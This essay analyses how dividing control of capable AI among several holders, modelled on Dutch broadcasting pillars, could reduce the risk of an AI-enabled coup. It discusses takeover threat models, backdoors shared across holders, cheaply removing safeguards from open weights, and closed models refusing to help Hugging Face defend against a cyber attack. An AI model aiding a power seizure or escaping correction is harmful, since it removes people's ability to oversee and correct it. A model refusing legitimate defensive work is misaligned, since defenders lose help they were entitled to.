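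*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power alone does not establish that disempowerment would be permanent, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues' explanation is that these means have depended on people refusing to cooperate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also warns that spreading access widely is not automatically safe.

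### Four holders compared with one

A calculation shows when more holders would help. Suppose that, over some period, any holder of a very capable system has a 10% chance (an arbitrary figure) of being willing to join a seizure of power. If one organization holds the only system, the risk is 10%. If four organizations hold equal systems and decide independently, the risk depends on how many of them a takeover would need.

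| Holders needed for a takeover | Chance that enough of the four are willing |
|---|---|
| One | 34% |
| Two | 5.2% |
| Three | 0.4% |
| All four | 0.01% |

If any one of the four controllers could take over alone, dividing control would more than triple the risk, because there would be four possible plotters instead of one. If a takeover required two of them, division would roughly halve the risk, and if it required three or four, the risk would almost disappear.

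The calculation also assumes that the holders fail independently. If there were a 2% chance of one event capturing all four at once, such as a backdoor in a model they all adapted, the chance of losing at least three would rise from 0.4% to about 2.4%. Adding more holders would not bring it below 2%.

Independence is difficult to achieve in the AI market. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so a failure at these firms could spread to many companies at once. A church, a union and a humanist league that all rented the same firm's model would share a weak point despite their different members and instructions.

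### What rival holders could do

The best argument for dividing control of AI among several holders is that a plotter would have to win over or defeat all the others. In an ordinary dictatorship the leader can promote loyal people to every important post, but an independent association chooses its own board. Before the war, the Dutch national socialists tried to enter the local boards of only one broadcaster, and they failed to get a foothold even there.

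Rival holders could also expose one another's takeover attempts. A warning system that reports only to a chief executive is useless if the chief executive is the plotter. If each holder's AI sent copies of its security alerts to the others, a plotter would have to suppress them in several places. Rivals also have a motive to look for signs of a plot, much as the broadcasting associations watched one another's programmes for insults.

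The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coup plotters seize the broadcasting station to convince the rest of the army that they have already won. Independent organizations with their own channels could contradict them. AI might make this harder by letting plotters flood those channels with convincing fakes, but listeners who already know an organization have some reason to trust its account.

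Existing organizations also have members, buildings, money and experience acting together. A union can call a strike and a church can hide people. Stanger similarly writes, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, that the ban on chemical weapons held because military organizations had come to accept it as their own rule. She wants the public to develop comparable habits with AI, which people are more likely to do in a library or congregation than as individual customers.

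Strikes work because rulers need the strikers' labour, and AI could reduce that need. If AI systems could run the ports, the power stations and the tax office, a union might keep all its members and still be unable to stop anything. The Dutch broadcasting associations had large memberships in May 1940, and each of them went back on the air under German supervision. This suggests that an organization's ability to resist is of little use unless its leaders have agreed in advance when to use it.

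### From speaking to acting

Airtime let a group speak but gave it little other power. The VARA could not take the KRO off the air, however skilfully it used its 20% of the airtime. A capable AI system could break into a rival's computers, copy its model or cut off its electricity, so giving every group such a system may be more like giving each one an army than giving it airtime.

The reply is that the others would have AI too, and could use it for defence. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came under cyber attack in 2026. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on the Japanese trade site @IT, reports that the company asked closed frontier models for help, but their built-in safeguards made them refuse. It defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A group that can use only a commercial model depends on the supplier's rules even when it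 is under attack.

Defence works only while the holders remain roughly equal, and AI shares might not stay equal as airtime did. The KRO had 20% of airtime in 1930 and still had 20% in 1939, but a holder of AI can use one system to improve the next. Two holders might start level, with one doubling what it can do with its chips every six months and the other every nine. After three years the first would have doubled six times and the second four times, so the first could do four times as much with the same hardware.

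The holders could agree to share any major improvement after a fixed delay. This would be easier than sharing airtime, since a model can be copied without taking it from its owner. It would also remove much of the reward for being first. A holder planning a coup would not report its best system.

### Coalitions

The table above treats each holder's decision as separate, but holders can talk to one another. Dutch groups formed coalitions as soon as they had something to gain. The KRO and the NCRV applied together for the second wavelength in 1926, and politicians from the religious parties dominated the commission that censored the socialists in the 1930s. Both efforts worked through ministers and the law rather than a coup, and a coalition of AI holders would probably start the same way. For example, three holders with 20% each could vote to reduce the fourth holder's share and present the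 change as a reform.

A coalition that wanted to seize power outright would be harder to form. Its members would have to agree on who would rule afterwards, and each would know that the others had AI systems strong enough to use against it. They would also have to hide the plan from the remaining holders, who would be using their own systems to look for signs of it. A shared victory would offer less to partners whose beliefs differed more.

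AI might help two groups of plotters who do not trust each other. They could jointly build a system, inspect it, and let it enforce their bargain, an option human conspirators have never had. The best protection is probably to make the first steps of a takeover difficult by requiring every large holder's consent before anyone changes the shares of control. The model for this rule is Lijphart's minority veto, although he was describing a custom among Dutch leaders, not a legal right.

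### Seizing the data centres

Divided ownership would matter little if all the holders' chips were in one building. In 1940 a single company ran the Dutch transmitters, and the Germans took control of them within a day. A government could do the same to a public AI cluster with soldiers, and a hacker might do it by taking over the software that assigns computing time.

The holders could keep their chips at separate sites, with separate operators and power supplies, and store copies of their models elsewhere. An intruder would have to break into several sites, and the first break-in would alert the others. This would help most against hackers and private plotters, and less against a state, which can send police to every site on the same night. Moving some of the chips abroad would put them out of the home government's reach, but the host government could still seize them.

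The state could also gain an advantage without seizing anything. Stanger describes an executive order of June 2026 under which American AI companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to models that the National Security Agency designates. The benchmarking is classified, and the government will not publish the framework for carrying out the order. Early access may be a sensible way to find security flaws. But if officials in the executive were the ones attempting a takeover, they would have up to a month's lead, and nobody outside the arrangement would know which models they had.

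Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want public AI infrastructure so that the state and the people have their own capabilities and do not depend on companies. They treat the state and the people as separate holders of power. A single public cluster could serve both, but only the state would control access to it. To protect against a coup, it would be better to buy smaller clusters for several independent bodies, even if they cost more to run.

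### Firms, foreign laboratories and open-weight models

A national scheme for sharing control would not cover most AI. In 1989 commercial channels easily avoided Dutch rules by broadcasting under a foreign licence, and AI models cross borders more easily than television does. In Davidson's scenarios, the plotters are mostly heads of leading companies and governments. Even if the Netherlands divided a public computing cluster perfectly among its social groups, that would do little to stop an American executive with a far larger one.

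A Dutch scheme would not govern the American or Chinese suppliers whose models are already widespread. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of the text that companies processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. This is hard to compare with the three American firms' 88%, which covers a different year and a much wider set of customers.

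A group could also get around divided control by using open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of their lag, measured by how long they took to reach scores that closed models had achieved earlier. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A group that refused to use Chinese models would therefore almost double its delay.

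The gap seems larger for hacking, the skill that matters most in many coup scenarios. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities, while Epoch's May estimate for general capability was four months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar cyber estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute.

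The delay could grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, suggests that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, might fall up to nine months behind. It cites American rules that have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American companies' improving defenses against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Nine months is a projection, but Raschka measured the gap at 93 days about a week later.

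These delays both help and hurt divided control. Open models shorten the time a company has a capability to itself, and a well-equipped outsider can probably do what its leaders alone can do today within three to nine months. But the company will have advanced by then, so a plotter inside it would always have a lead of that length over outsiders. A three-month lead might matter little for writing letters but a great deal for finding flaws in an army's software.

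The outsiders also depend on a few companies continuing to publish their models. According to @IT, Meta moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, Moonshot tightened its licence terms, and Kimi K3 is too large to realistically run on a local computer. In July 2026 the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies signed a letter against restrictions on open models. A government that wanted to keep others from having capable AI could present such a ban as a security measure.

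A scheme can still be useful without covering all AI. Governments decide which systems command their own drones, police databases and tax records, and they could divide control of those first. A foreign model cannot make arrests in Amsterdam unless a Dutch authority or an intruder connects it to the systems needed to do so. Buying from several suppliers may therefore protect a small country better than trying to match the leading laboratories.

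### More holders, more misuse

A single holder could cause some harms alone. A group that wanted to spread a disease or shut down a hospital network would not have to defeat the other groups, so the first row of the table applies. With eight holders instead of four, the chance that at least one was willing to do such a thing would rise from 34% to 57%.

A group that has a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites a finding by the research centre Palisade Research that training away the safeguards of even the biggest model in Meta's Llama family cost about $200. The chapter still credits open models with democratic value because they spread power over the technology, but it does not claim that this settles the question.

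One compromise is to give groups wide freedom with ordinary models and put dangerous capabilities under shared control. Whoever ran the shared system would then have the exclusive access that the scheme was supposed to prevent. Requiring three of the four holders to approve each use would reduce the chance of a majority willing to support a takeover to 0.4% under the earlier assumptions, but it would also cause delays. Hugging Face could not have waited for three boards to meet during the attack, so defenders would need emergency access that the other holders could review afterwards.

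Holders might also lose control of their own systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that control is not always zero-sum and that several parties can lose it at the same time. Four groups racing to keep up with one another might each skip safety checks that a single cautious organization would do. But a single organization can also be careless, and nobody would be in a position to point it out.

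### What the common rules would have to cover

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that communities cannot run AI by voluntary agreement alone. Someone has to pay for the computing infrastructure, set technical standards, settle disputes over data, and protect small projects from richer companies. An organized minority can take over a community's meetings, and it is often unclear who belongs to the community. The essay uses Marx's objection to the anarchist Proudhon, that changing the owners cannot decentralize production if the process itself has to be central.

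This criticism is aimed at activists who want community-owned, task-specific models, so it does not fully apply to a scheme with legal status and public money, both of which the Dutch associations had. But even an association run by its members would need thousands of chips working together to train a leading model.

The institute prefers the economist Elinor Ostrom's idea of nested institutions, in which local bodies govern what they know best and a higher body handles what they cannot. Farmers around Valencia divide irrigation water through local associations, and a tribunal settles disputes between communities. For AI, doctors' organizations could judge medical systems, while states would deal with dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights.

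This would be a good way to govern AI in hospitals, but it would be less effective against a coup. The institute accepts that no number of such bodies would end the concentration of frontier models in a few companies. It hopes that licensing bodies, insurers and public buyers could still force those companies to be accountable to many parties. An insurer can refuse to cover a clinic that uses an unsafe model, but it has no similar power over a general with a private supply of AI agents.

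A scheme for dividing control would therefore need common rules about power as well as technical standards.

| Subject | What the rule would require |
|---|---|
| Forbidden orders | No holder's system helps to overthrow the government, rig an election or attack another holder |
| Secret loyalties | At least two rival holders inspect each model, its training record and its tamper-proof logs |
| Dangerous capabilities | A short list, identity checks for users, and joint approval outside emergencies |
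| Data centres | Separate sites and operators, with no single switch for all of them |
| Large leads | Other holders get access to a major advance within a fixed time |
| Government use | Several suppliers for military and police systems, and no merging of citizens' records without a law |
| Money and disputes | Guaranteed funding that a minister cannot stop at will, and a court that hears complaints |

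Rivals could inspect a holder's model without reading its members' conversations. Stanger notes that Apple's Private Cloud Compute can already prove what software its machines are running without revealing what users do on them. The same method could show that a holder was running the model its rivals had inspected.

Somebody would still have to enforce the rules. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modeled on Wall Street's industry-funded regulator. Stanger objects that companies that set up their own supervisor also control its remit and how long it lasts. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose independent bodies with the power to demand evidence, and time limits on any authority that people delegate to AI. Both measures would help here, provided that no single minister could appoint all the members of such a body.

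The ban on forbidden orders raises the hardest problem, because an AI that follows the law can stop a general who ignores parliament, but a leader who already controls parliament can change the law first. Letting the AI decide which laws are legitimate would avoid this, but it would also make the AI harder to correct when it was wrong. It would be safer to write a few prohibitions into the common rules and require every large holder's consent and a long waiting period to change them, though mistakes would then be slow to fix. The Dutch airtime shares of 1930 lasted 35 years without any such protection, interrupted only by the occupation.
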